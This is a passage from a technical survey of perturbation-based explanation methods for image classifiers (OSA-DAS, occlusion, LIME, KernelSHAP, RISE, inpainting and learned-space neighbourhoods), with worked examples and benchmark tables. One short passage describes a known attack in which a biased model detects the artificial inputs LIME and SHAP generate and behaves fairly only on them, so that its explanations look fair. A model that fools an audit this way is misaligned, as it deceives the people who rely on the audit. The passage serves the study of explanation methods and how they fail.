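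Comparing subspaces also discards some information, so OSA-DAS can miss a region if hiding it moves the features in directions that the augmented copies already span. Suppose two copies of the full picture have the feature vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the same two copies with the head hidden have $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each pair spans the whole plane, so $\bar r = 0$, although the first copy's features have turned by 90 degrees. Comparing each copy with its own masked version would detect the change. The cosines are 0 and 0.96, so the average difference, measured as one minus the cosine, is 0.52.

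The network uses the same feature vector to score every class, so the map is not specific to "dog". If hiding the ball beside our dog changes the features, the ball gets a high score on the map even when the class score for "dog" stays the same. Valois and colleagues regard this independence from the label as an advantage, especially for pictures that the network misclassifies. OSA-DAS therefore explains the network's internal description of the picture, whereas plain occlusion explains the score of one label.

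### Results against plain occlusion

To evaluate the maps, Valois and colleagues introduced a measure called *minimal size*. Starting from an empty picture, one adds pixels in order of attributed importance until every number in the feature vector is within 0.01 of its value for the full picture. The minimal size is the share of pixels needed, so lower is better. They combine it with the insertion and deletion scores in an *overall* measure:

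$$\text{overall} = \frac{\text{insertion} - \text{deletion}}{\text{minimal size}}.$$

They tested three networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures: ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-V2. The *Supplementary Material for Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation* (2024) gives the scores for each network. The overall scores of the separate networks below follow from the other three columns:

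| Network | Method | Minimal size (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | OSA-DAS | 0.231 | 0.331 | 0.539 | 0.901 |
| Average | Plain occlusion | 0.251 | 0.328 | 0.549 | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | OSA-DAS | 0.137 | 0.291 | 0.530 | 1.74 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain occlusion | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.456 | 0.70 |
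| ViT-B | OSA-DAS | 0.346 | 0.311 | 0.507 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B | Plain occlusion | 0.343 | 0.295 | 0.521 | 0.66 |
| Swin-V2 | OSA-DAS | 0.210 | 0.387 | 0.579 | 0.91 |
| Swin-V2 | Plain occlusion | 0.155 | 0.410 | 0.670 | 1.68 |

On average, OSA-DAS is better on minimal size and the overall score, the two measures introduced with it, and slightly worse on insertion and deletion, the two standard ones. The overall score isn't independent evidence, because it is insertion minus deletion divided by minimal size, and OSA-DAS leads only after the division. Before it, OSA-DAS has 0.208 and plain occlusion has 0.221. The lead in minimal size comes entirely from ResNet-50. On both transformers, plain occlusion has the better minimal size and overall score.

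Valois and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion scores favour methods that use the class probability, since the scores depend on it. By the same reasoning, minimal size favours OSA-DAS, because both use the feature vector. We also cannot compare minimal sizes between networks, because the tolerance is fixed at 0.01 and a network whose features are numerically smaller will meet it sooner.

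Integrated Gradients had the lowest average deletion score, at 0.234, lower than either occlusion method's. But its minimal size was 0.518 and its insertion score was only 0.267.

Plain occlusion used far more masks, about 9,216 per picture, but OSA-DAS runs the network 32 times for each mask. With the 256 masks used in its smaller experiments, OSA-DAS needs $32 \times 257 = 8{,}224$ runs, which saves little computation compared with the 9,217 runs for plain occlusion. It also needs more memory, which limits the number of masks and copies.

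Valois and colleagues write that both methods used masks of the same size, and give 64 × 64 pixels for OSA-DAS, but the supplement lists 32 pixels for plain occlusion. If the supplement is right, some of the difference between the scores may come from mask size rather than augmentation.

### Removing the augmentation

Valois and colleagues tested the parts of OSA-DAS separately on ResNet-50, using 2,500 ImageNet training pictures and the overall measure. Removing the augmentation made the maps significantly worse. The maps remained good over a range of augmentation strengths, so the method doesn't depend on one exact setting. About 256 masks were enough for good results.

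That last result supports using augmented copies, but it doesn't isolate their contribution. Without augmentation, each set contains a single feature vector, so each subspace is a line and only one canonical angle remains. The test therefore removes both the variety of the pictures and most of the subspace comparison. The number of angles had a large effect in another test, where 32 angles gave more than twice the overall score of one angle and the gains levelled off beyond that. If that test also used 32 copies, the levelling off is expected, because 32 vectors span at most 32 dimensions.

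Replacing the 32 augmented copies with 32 noisy copies made by Lengerich and colleagues' method could separate the two effects, because it would keep the subspaces and all their angles but remove the tilts and colour changes. If the maps stayed equally good, the benefit would come from comparing many vectors rather than from ordinary augmentation in particular. The test should also include the two transformers, because OSA-DAS had the better overall score only on ResNet-50.

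## Comparison with neighbourhoods made by masking

OSA-DAS hides regions of augmented copies, whereas the better-known masking methods (occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE) hide regions of the original picture without changing its angle, lighting or framing. All four run the classifier on partly hidden pictures and turn the outputs into an attribution map. They differ in which regions they hide together and how they combine the outputs, and these choices can change which region seems most important.

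### Occlusion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ran plain occlusion by moving a square of 64 × 64 pixels in steps of 8 pixels. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the square has 21 positions in each direction, so a map takes 441 runs of the classifier, plus one on the unoccluded picture. Away from the edges, each pixel lies under the square in 64 of these positions, and its score can be the average drop in the class score over them.

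Occlusion needs no random sampling and no fitted model. However, it never hides two separate regions at once, so it misses any evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the picture.

### LIME

LIME hides many regions together and uses a linear model to work out each one's share. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for any classifier, including classifiers of text. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the software does with a picture by default:

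1. Divide the picture into $d$ *superpixels*, which are connected patches of similar colour.
2. Draw an on-off vector $z$ with one entry per superpixel, each equal to 1 with probability one half.
3. Keep the superpixels with a 1, and paint each of the others in its own average colour.
4. Run the classifier on the result and store the output $y$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 versions, and give each one a weight $\pi$ that falls as more superpixels are hidden.
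6. Fit a linear model to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

7. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients $\beta_j$, usually five of them.

If $s$ of the $d$ superpixels are hidden, the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

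The full picture has weight 1, a half-hidden one about 0.5 and a completely hidden one about 0.0003. The penalty $\lambda$ has little effect with 1,000 versions and about 60 superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues originally described a slightly different method, which greys out the hidden superpixels, varies the number of visible ones more widely, and limits the number of non-zero coefficients.

### A photograph with three regions

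Suppose the dog photograph has only three regions: the dog's head, its body and the lawn. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 when all three are hidden. Showing the lawn adds 0.2, and showing the head, the body or both adds 0.6.

| Visible regions | Probability of "dog" | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, lawn | 0.9 | 1 |
| Head, body | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Head, lawn | 0.9 | 0.76 |
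| Body, lawn | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Head | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Body | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| Lawn | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

Occlusion compares the first row with the next three. Hiding the lawn lowers the score by 0.2, but hiding only the head or only the body does not lower it, so the map shows only the lawn.

For LIME, take each of the eight versions once and drop the penalty. The weighted fit is approximately

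$$\hat y = 0.48 + 0.14\,z_{\text{head}} + 0.14\,z_{\text{body}} + 0.20\,z_{\text{lawn}}.$$

The lawn still ranks first, although the dog accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 difference between the full picture and the fully hidden one. This is because most of the weight falls on versions with at most one region hidden, and in those part of the dog is always visible. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.3 for the head, 0.3 for the body and 0.2 for the lawn.

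Both answers are valid. The first describes the effect of hiding a little of the picture, and the second describes the effect of hiding a lot. But a user who sees only the highlighted lawn can't tell which effect the map shows.

In practice LIME answers the second question. Garreau and Mardaoui counted 60 superpixels per picture on average. When each is hidden with probability one half, nearly every version has about 30 hidden, so the neighbourhood, though often described as local, consists mostly of pictures with about half their content missing. A version with fewer than 15 hidden turns up about once in 47,000 draws, which leaves almost no close neighbours for the weights to favour. If we added 57 irrelevant regions to the three in our example, the default coefficients of the head and body would be about 0.29 each, almost the same as without weights.

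### KernelSHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) kept the linear model and chose the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values, which we also used to divide a unit's variance among augmentations. Here, a region's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the classifier's output over all the orders in which we can reveal the regions. The head adds 0.6 if we reveal it before the body and nothing if we reveal it after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the head's value is 0.3. The body's value is also 0.3, and the lawn's is 0.2.

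The weight of a version with $k$ of $M$ regions visible is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}.$$

The KernelSHAP weight of a version with $k$ of the $M$ regions visible is infinite for $k = 0$ and $k = M$, which forces the linear model to reproduce the classifier exactly on the empty and the full picture. With three regions, the other six versions each have weight 1/3. With 60 regions, the 60 versions that show a single region have a total weight of 1, while the far more numerous versions that show 30 have a total weight of 0.066. KernelSHAP therefore puts far more weight than LIME on versions with one region hidden, but it puts the same weight on versions with one region visible as on those with one hidden.

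Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only linear attributions with three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the attributions and the constant add up to the classifier's output for the original picture. *Missingness* means that an absent region gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if a classifier changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, its attribution does not fall. LIME lacks local accuracy in our example, since its linear model predicts 0.95 for the full photograph and the classifier returns 0.9.

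The theorem assumes that we know the classifier's output when some regions are missing. But a network needs a value for every pixel, so we have to choose how to fill the missing regions. Each choice yields its own set of Shapley values, and every set satisfies the three properties.

### RISE

RISE does without superpixels and without a fitted model. For each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues fill a 7 × 7 grid with random zeros and ones in equal proportion, enlarge it by bilinear interpolation to 256 × 256, and cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset. Multiplying the picture by the mask $M_i$ dims some areas smoothly to nothing. The score of a pixel $p$ is an average of the masks, weighted by the class probability:

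$$S(p) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(p).$$

The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable, which switching 50,176 pixels independently would not. It also avoids tiny scattered changes, which can affect a network's output disproportionately. The random offset varies the position of the cell borders.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if we ignore the soft edges, $S(p)$ is the mean prediction over the versions in which the pixel is visible. In the three-region photograph this mean is 0.80 for the head, 0.80 for the body and 0.75 for the lawn. The mean over all eight versions is 0.65, and a region with no effect would score 0.65 as well, so only the differences from that mean are informative. They are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, exactly half the coefficients of the equally weighted linear fit. That is no coincidence. Garreau and Mardaoui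 show that when LIME's weights are equal, its coefficients approach

$$\beta_j = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

RISE and equally weighted LIME must rank the regions identically if they use the same regions, fill masked regions the same way and mask each region with probability one half. In practice, their maps differ because they use different mask shapes and numbers of runs.

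Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet pictures by deletion and insertion scores:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE scores best on every metric, but it needs many more runs of the classifier. It used 8,000 masks per image on ResNet-50 and 4,000 on VGG-16, compared with 1,000 for LIME. The comparison doesn't show whether LIME would match RISE with as many runs and finer regions.

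*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs RISE with 4,000 masks as a control for methods that use a network's internals. The reasoning is that if such a method does no better than RISE, access to the internals adds nothing. RISE is an imperfect control because it has its own neighbourhood of half-hidden images, and whether an internal method outperforms it may depend on how the network responds to those images.

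### The filling decides what a mask removes

Garreau and Mardaoui work out what LIME returns for a model whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values. If $\lambda_u$ is the weight of pixel $u$, $x_u$ its value and $\bar x_u$ its replacement, the coefficient of region $J_j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar x_u).$$

A region that resembles its replacement gets a coefficient near zero, however heavily the model relies on it.

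This matters for LIME's default filling, which paints a region in its average colour and so removes the texture but keeps the colour. Suppose the lawn consists of two pixels with green values 0.5 and 0.7, and the model multiplies each value by 4. The lawn then adds 4.8 to the score. Painting both pixels with their average, 0.6, leaves that sum unchanged, so LIME gives the lawn a coefficient of 0, whereas the coefficient would be 4.8 if the pixels were painted black.

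A default LIME analysis could therefore miss the lawn when explaining a classifier that recognises lawns by their greenness. A hue or greyscale augmentation would reveal the reliance on colour, because it changes the colour and keeps the grass blades. Augmented copies also do better than masks on a related example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Whichever superpixels we hide, the rest of the picture is still sepia, so no selection of regions can explain the prediction.

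No single fill colour is neutral. Filling with black makes a region that is already black look unimportant, which Garreau and Mardaoui show on a handwritten digit whose dark background the model weighted heavily. RISE multiplies masked pixels by zero, and *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that doing this to a preprocessed picture amounts to filling with a constant colour. Preprocessing usually subtracts the average colour of the training pictures, so the fill colour in RISE is typically a dull grey-brown. One quick check is to repeat the analysis with two different fill colours and trust only the regions that keep their rank.

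### Segmentation

Superpixel borders also affect LIME's results. For example, a detector might return 1 only if the dog's whole muzzle is visible. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the muzzle lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the muzzle crosses $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. For two superpixels that is 0.5 each, even if one contains only the tip of the nose.

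When the muzzle is split into five superpixels, each coefficient is 0.0625 and their sum is 0.31, though the muzzle matters as much as before. Shapley values would give each superpixel 0.2, for a total of 1. LIME's top five superpixels can therefore leave out an object split into many superpixels and include a less important object covered by a single superpixel.

*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise interferes with the segmentation and produces superpixels of very unequal size, and that the automatic borders cut badly through objects partly hidden by others. It also finds, on medical images, that LIME is biased towards sharp boundaries between superpixels. LIMEcraft therefore lets the user outline the object of interest, such as a skin lesion, before the program divides up the rest. This gives cleaner regions but makes the map depend on what the user already believed to be important.

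### Pictures unlike the training data

A photograph with 30 of its 60 superpixels painted over looks like nothing in ImageNet. Masking can even add evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture pasted onto a plain canvas, which a classifier may confidently label "balloon". Such an accident affects only one of thousands of data points in LIME or RISE, but it can determine a region's score in occlusion.

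The difference between real and altered inputs also allows deliberate deception. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a biased model can detect LIME's and SHAP's artificial inputs and make unbiased predictions on them, so that its explanations look fair. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, reproduced the attack on data about criminal reoffending, using a model that relied on race for real people and on an unrelated column for artificial ones. The attack would be harder with augmented copies, since the model would first have to tell a tilted photograph from an upright one.

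### Sampling noise

Two runs of LIME on the same picture return different coefficients because they draw different versions. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge as the number of versions $n$ grows, but their guarantee requires $n$ to be of the order of $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. With $d = 60$ superpixels, the default $\nu$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is more than $10^{40}$ versions. They acknowledge that the bound is poor when $d$ is large or $\nu$ is small.

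If the linear model's prediction is typically off by 0.2 for a masked version of the image, each coefficient has a standard error of about $2 \times 0.2/\sqrt{1000} = 0.013$. If 60 superpixels share a total effect of 0.8, their average coefficient is also about 0.013. LIME can then find a superpixel with a coefficient of 0.1 quite reliably, but the order of those with much smaller coefficients is mostly due to chance.

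RISE has the same problem at each pixel, and Petsiuk and colleagues show noisy maps among their failure cases. Part of this noise is avoidable, because it comes from dividing by the expected number of masks that show a pixel (2,000 out of 4,000) instead of the actual number. If the outputs have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.28, as in the three-region photograph, the score of a region with no effect has a standard error of 0.012. Dividing by the actual number of masks that show the region would halve this to 0.006.

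For smooth models, LIME's explanations can be approximated with less computation. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged 20 gradients on the straight line between the picture and its fully painted-over version, multiplied them by the change in each pixel, and added up the results within each superpixel. This amounts to Integrated Gradients with LIME's regions. For a network with one hidden layer, the top five superpixels agreed almost perfectly with LIME's (a Jaccard index of 0.99). For three large ImageNet networks, the index was between 0.35 and 0.43, against 0.05 for a random choice, so the approximation can't replace LIME for networks like these.

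### Which neighbours count as close

LIME's weights depend only on how many superpixels are hidden, regardless of their size or content. Painting over a patch of clear sky in its average colour hardly changes the photograph, while painting over the dog's head changes it a great deal, but both versions get the same weight.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found a similar fault in the versions of LIME and SHAP for tabular data, which replace a hidden feature with values from other examples. Their test function is $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise, with $x_2$ fixed at 2. Near the jump at $x_1 = 0$, a small change in $x_1$ can flip the output's sign, so $x_1$ should matter most there. But on each side of the jump, both methods gave $x_1$ the same attribution at every distance, because they compared the example with the whole population.

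An augmentation neighbourhood avoids this fault if we set its ranges sensibly, because an image tilted by two degrees is closer to the original than a half-hidden one.

### An experiment with four kinds of filling

Grey patches might be a poor choice simply because they remove information without putting anything in its place. Guidotti, Monreale and Cariaggi (2019), in *Investigating Neighborhood Generation Methods for Explanations of Obscure Image Classifiers*, tested this by filling the holes with pieces of other photographs. They replaced LIME's superpixels with a regular grid, which makes pieces easy to exchange, and compared four ways to fill a hidden cell:

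- LIME# paints it in a plain colour, as LIME does.
- R-LIME# inserts the corresponding cell of a photograph chosen at random.
- C-LIME# inserts a cell from a similar photograph. The program sorts the photographs into 20 clusters by their appearance at very low resolution and draws from the cluster that matches the picture.
- H-LIME# decides at random, with equal probability, whether to draw from the matching cluster or from another.

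They explained Inception v3's predictions for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 20 classes such as "red wolf", "wall clock" and "tricycle". For every photograph they cut out by hand the *reference area*, the part that shows the labelled object. *Precision* is the share of the $n$ highest-ranked regions that lie wholly inside this area. *Recall* is the share of the area's pixels that those regions cover. The *F-measure* combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, with more emphasis on precision:

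$$F = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

Grids of 8 × 8 worked better than finer ones. Their cells have about 1,406 pixels each, nearly the same as LIME's average superpixel, so the size of the regions is unlikely to explain the differences in these results:

| Measure | Regions shown | LIME | LIME# | R-LIME# | C-LIME# | H-LIME# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.477 | 0.473 | 0.495 |
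| Precision | 15 | 0.437 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| Precision | 20 | 0.406 | 0.436 | 0.416 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Precision | 25 | 0.384 | 0.411 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.415 |
| Precision | 30 | 0.367 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.396 |
| F-measure | 10 | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.382 |
| F-measure | 15 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.386 | 0.383 | 0.399 |
| F-measure | 20 | 0.391 | 0.409 | 0.389 | 0.390 | 0.403 |
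| F-measure | 25 | 0.384 | 0.404 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.401 |
| F-measure | 30 | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.397 |

The plain colour did at least as well as the photographs. LIME# has the best F-measure in every row, and H-LIME# has slightly better precision with 15 or more regions. Switching from superpixels to a grid raised precision by about 0.03, as much as most changes of filling did.

All these gaps are small compared with the variation between photographs, which has a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.26 for precision and 0.16 to 0.21 for the F-measure. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the mean precision is about 0.008. LIME#'s lead of 0.036 over LIME at 10 regions is therefore probably real, though it would be hard to notice on a single photograph.

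Guidotti and colleagues conclude that filling holes with similar content keeps the method from finding the relevant areas, because a cell from a similar picture may not change the prediction. The idea is plausible, but the averages barely support it, since C-LIME# and R-LIME# never differ by more than 0.005 and C-LIME# is ahead in several rows.

Like the localisation test of Augmented Grad-CAM, this test gives high scores to maps that outline the object, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used. None of the fillings produced a realistic picture. Even filling half the grid's cells with pieces of other photographs left seams throughout the image. The experiment shows that content from real photographs isn't enough, but it doesn't test whether a seamless filling would help.

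### Filling the holes with a generative model

A generative model can fill a hole to match its surroundings, which is called *inpainting*. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) applies this to LIME and to a sliding patch. Its variant LIME-G keeps LIME's superpixels, samples and weights, and changes only the fill, from grey to generated content. If the dog is hidden, the model might extend the lawn across the gap. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, can also fill the gap, but it may need to run a large network many times for each copy.

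Inpainting comes close to Lundberg and Lee's definition of the output for a partly hidden input. They define it as the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the visible part, and a perfect inpainter would draw its fillings from exactly those inputs. Lundberg and Lee simplify by treating the features as independent or by using average values, so KernelSHAP creates unrealistic combinations in practice.

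Realistic filling can give credit to a region that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if it sees a dog's head and 0 if not, and ignores the lawn. With everything hidden, the inpainter draws a dog's head in half of its pictures. With only the lawn visible, it draws one in 70%, because dogs are common on lawns. The average output is therefore 0.5 with nothing visible, 0.7 with only the lawn visible, and 1 whenever the head is visible. Revealing the lawn adds 0.2 if we do it first and nothing if we do it after revealing the head, so the lawn's Shapley value is 0.1. The head's is 0.4.

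The lawn gets credit for a prediction it did not affect. If the filling did not depend on the lawn, the values would be 0 and 0.5, which is right for this classifier. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues mention the same objection and call the use of such conditional fillings controversial.

Occlusion with an inpainter can have the opposite problem. If only the head is hidden, a good inpainter will fill in a new one based on the visible body, so the prediction stays the same and the head seems irrelevant.

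### Neighbours in a learned space

Neighbours can also be drawn from a compact description of the data instead of by repairing masked pictures. Jia, Bailey and colleagues (2019) do this in *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations*. Their method, LEAP, takes the training examples nearest to the input and uses their distances to estimate how many independent directions the data have locally. It then uses principal component analysis to find that number of main directions, draws random points in the space they span, and maps the points back to ordinary inputs.

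They tested LEAP on tabular data with a logistic regression as the black box, so that they knew the true weights. Averaged over 11 data sets, the cosine similarity between the explanation and those weights was 0.92 for LEAP and 0.86 for LIME's usual Gaussian noise.

Applying LEAP directly to pixels would be difficult because even the photographs nearest to our dog photograph differ from it in almost every pixel, and moving between them produces cross-fades. LEAP also shares a limitation with augmented copies. If the neighbours vary in only three directions, the outputs determine only three slopes.

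Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *LioNets*, create neighbours in the classifier's own feature space. They add random noise to the input's feature vector, use a trained decoder to turn each altered vector back into an input, run the network on the result, and fit a linear model. They do this because inputs that look different may be practically identical to the network. In a small example, a LIME neighbour at a distance of 0.38 from the original had almost the same feature vector.

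In two tasks with text and two with sensor readings, the linear model's average error ranged from 0.00006 to 0.016 with LioNets and from 0.013 to 0.065 with LIME. Such a low error may only mean that the output varied little across the neighbours. A second measure counts how often changing a feature fails to move the output as its weight predicts. By this measure, LioNets beat LIME in two of the four tasks and lost in the other two. The product of gradient and input did better than both in the three tasks for which Mollas and colleagues report it.

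They also found decoders hard to train. Training would be harder for photographs, because 4,096 features only partly describe a picture and the decoder has to fill in the rest. Any made-up detail that affects the classifier's prediction would end up in the explanation.

### Shapley values with local references

Ordinary SHAP fills a hidden feature with values from reference examples and weights them all equally. *Neighbourhood SHAP*, by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, makes the replacements more local by giving more weight to references that resemble the input. The weight is proportional to $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the hidden part of the input and the corresponding part of the reference.

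Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.9 and we replace only the lawn. The probability is 0.95 with a slightly drier lawn and 0.6 with a car park. The equal-weight average is 0.775, so the original lawn has a value of $+0.125$. If we instead give the drier lawn a weight of 0.9 and the car park 0.1, the average rises to 0.915 and the value becomes $-0.015$. Both values are correct, because the original lawn raises the probability compared with backgrounds in general but slightly lowers it compared with similar lawns.

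The same reversal occurred in data on bicycle hire. For an unusually warm day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive value and the local version gave it a negative one. Both values are consistent with the data, since hiring rises with temperature overall but falls slightly as temperature increases among very warm days.

Changing the width $\sigma$ takes no new runs of the model, because it only changes the weights of stored outputs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the values over a range of widths. The values approach those of ordinary SHAP as $\sigma$ grows and go to zero as $\sigma$ shrinks. Very small widths also leave only a few references with any weight, which makes the values noisy.

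Their evidence on images is slight. They explained handwritten 8s using 100 reference images of 3s and 8s. The local values concentrated near the pen strokes. Removing the pixels marked by these values moved the prediction further towards 3 than removing those marked by ordinary values, but the difference was not significant. They advise against relying on Euclidean distance in high dimensions, and the shifted stripes showed that it would be a poor guide to resemblance between photographs.

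### Choosing a neighbourhood

These experiments mostly set one masking or sampling scheme against another. Valois and colleagues came nearer to testing augmentation against masking, but OSA-DAS uses both. A direct contest would need a common measure, and a probability curve has no pixels to delete or insert. Comparing the methods by the question each can answer is more useful:

| | Augmentation | Masking | Noise | Generated neighbours |
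|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Angle, position, colour, framing | Which regions are visible | Every pixel, independently | Content, as far as the generator allows |
| What stays fixed | Most of the content | Angle, lighting and the visible regions | Layout and broad colours | The visible part, or closeness in a learned space |
| Realism | High for mild changes, apart from borders and blur | Low, especially with half the picture hidden | Low, though faint noise is invisible | High if the generator is good |
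| Form of the answer | Curve or sensitivity for each transformation | Score for each region or pixel | Gradient map or linear weights | Score for each region or feature |
| Cost for one picture | Tens to hundreds of runs | About 440 for coarse occlusion, 1,000 for LIME, 4,000 to 8,000 for RISE | About 50 gradients for SmoothGrad | As for masking, plus generating every copy |
| Typical error | Cannot separate things that always appear together | Mistakes a reaction to the filling for evidence, or misses evidence with a substitute | Describes behaviour on inputs that never occur | Restores the hidden evidence, or credits regions that merely accompany it |

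## Testing stability and faithfulness

The attribution map of the dog photograph may mark the muzzle, while the map of a slightly darker copy marks the lawn. Augmented copies make such disagreements easy to measure, but it is harder to tell whether one of the maps is wrong or the classifier used different parts of the two images.

### Eight methods under six transformations

Tětková and Hansen measured the stability of eight explanation methods on a ResNet-50. They drew 500 ImageNet photographs at random and kept the 391 that the network classified correctly. They altered each photograph in equal steps with six transformations, one at a time. For each transformation, they chose a range wide enough that the average probability of the correct class fell by at least 10% at one end. The ranges for this network included rotations of up to 18 degrees, scaling of up to 11% and shifts of up to 6%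 of the image's size.

At each setting $c$, they computed the correlation $r(c)$ between the copy's map and the original map, after moving the original map in the same way as the picture. They left out any part that only one of the two pictures contained. They also recorded the class probability $p(c)$, raised the whole probability curve so that it starts from 1 at $c = 0$, and divided the area under one curve by the area under the other:

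$$S = \frac{\int r(c)\,dc}{\int \big[p(c) + 1 - p(0)\big]\,dc}.$$

If the probability of "dog" falls steadily from 0.92 to 0.80 at both ends of the range, the raised curve falls from 1 to 0.88 and averages 0.94. If the correlation averages 0.12, then $S = 0.128$.

| Method | Rotation | Shifting | Scaling | Brightness | Saturation | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 1.005 | 0.994 | 1.028 |
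| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.834 | 0.923 | 1.038 | 1.053 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.972 | 1.006 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.856 |
| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.437 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.229 | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.636 |
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.246 | 0.122 | 0.468 | 0.354 | 0.442 |
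| Input × Gradient | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.330 | 0.343 | 0.443 |

Deconvolution, like Guided Backprop, is a modified gradient. The three LRP versions use different rules in different layers. EpsilonPlusFlat, which uses the rule with $\beta = 0$ in the convolutional layers, is more stable in every column than EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, which uses $\beta = 1$. This is consistent with $\beta = 1$ allowing a much wider range of values.

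Tětková and Hansen conclude that explanations are usually less stable than predictions. This comparison is only approximate, because a correlation of 0.9 and a probability of 0.9 do not represent equal amounts of change, so a score of 1 does not necessarily mean that the two are equally stable. The probability changes little over these ranges, so $S$ is roughly the average correlation. The score of 0.127 for plain gradients under rotation is still very low as an average correlation.

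Part of the gap between colour changes and movements may come from interpolating the moved maps. Neighbouring pixels in a speckled gradient map can be nearly unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, shifting the map by half a pixel horizontally and vertically would replace each value with the average of four, and the correlation with the unshifted map would be only 0.5, though smooth maps lose much less. Moving a map and then back, without running the classifier again, would show how much interpolation alone lowers the correlation.

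Stronger augmentation in training made little difference to stability under brightness changes. The network in the table was trained with the wide version of TrivialAugment, and a second ResNet-50 trained without it had nearly the same stability scores. However, the second network was still trained on random crops, mirror images and erased rectangles, so the experiment does not show how maps behave in a network trained without any augmentation.

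### Why a stable map can be wrong

A method that drew the same soft disc in the middle of every image would be more stable than nearly every method in the table, even though it never used the classifier.

Guided Backprop is a real example of the same problem. It was stable but did poorly on *pixel flipping*, a test in which Tětková and Hansen blackened the pixels it ranked highest. Deconvolution also scored low on this test. The three LRP versions did well on both measures, so a method can do both, but we have to test stability and pixel flipping separately.

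An unstable map can also be right, if the classifier relied on the muzzle in the original photograph and on the lawn in the darker copy. Once we have ruled out an invalid copy, we can tell this apart from a noisy explanation method by hiding each region in both pictures:

1. Outline the region that each map marks, here the muzzle and the lawn.
2. Hide the muzzle in the original and in the copy, with the same filling, and record how far the raw "dog" score falls in each.
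3. Do the same with the lawn.
4. Hide both regions together in each picture.

The drops might look like this:

| Region hidden | Original | Darker copy, if the evidence changed | Darker copy, if the map is noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Lawn | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

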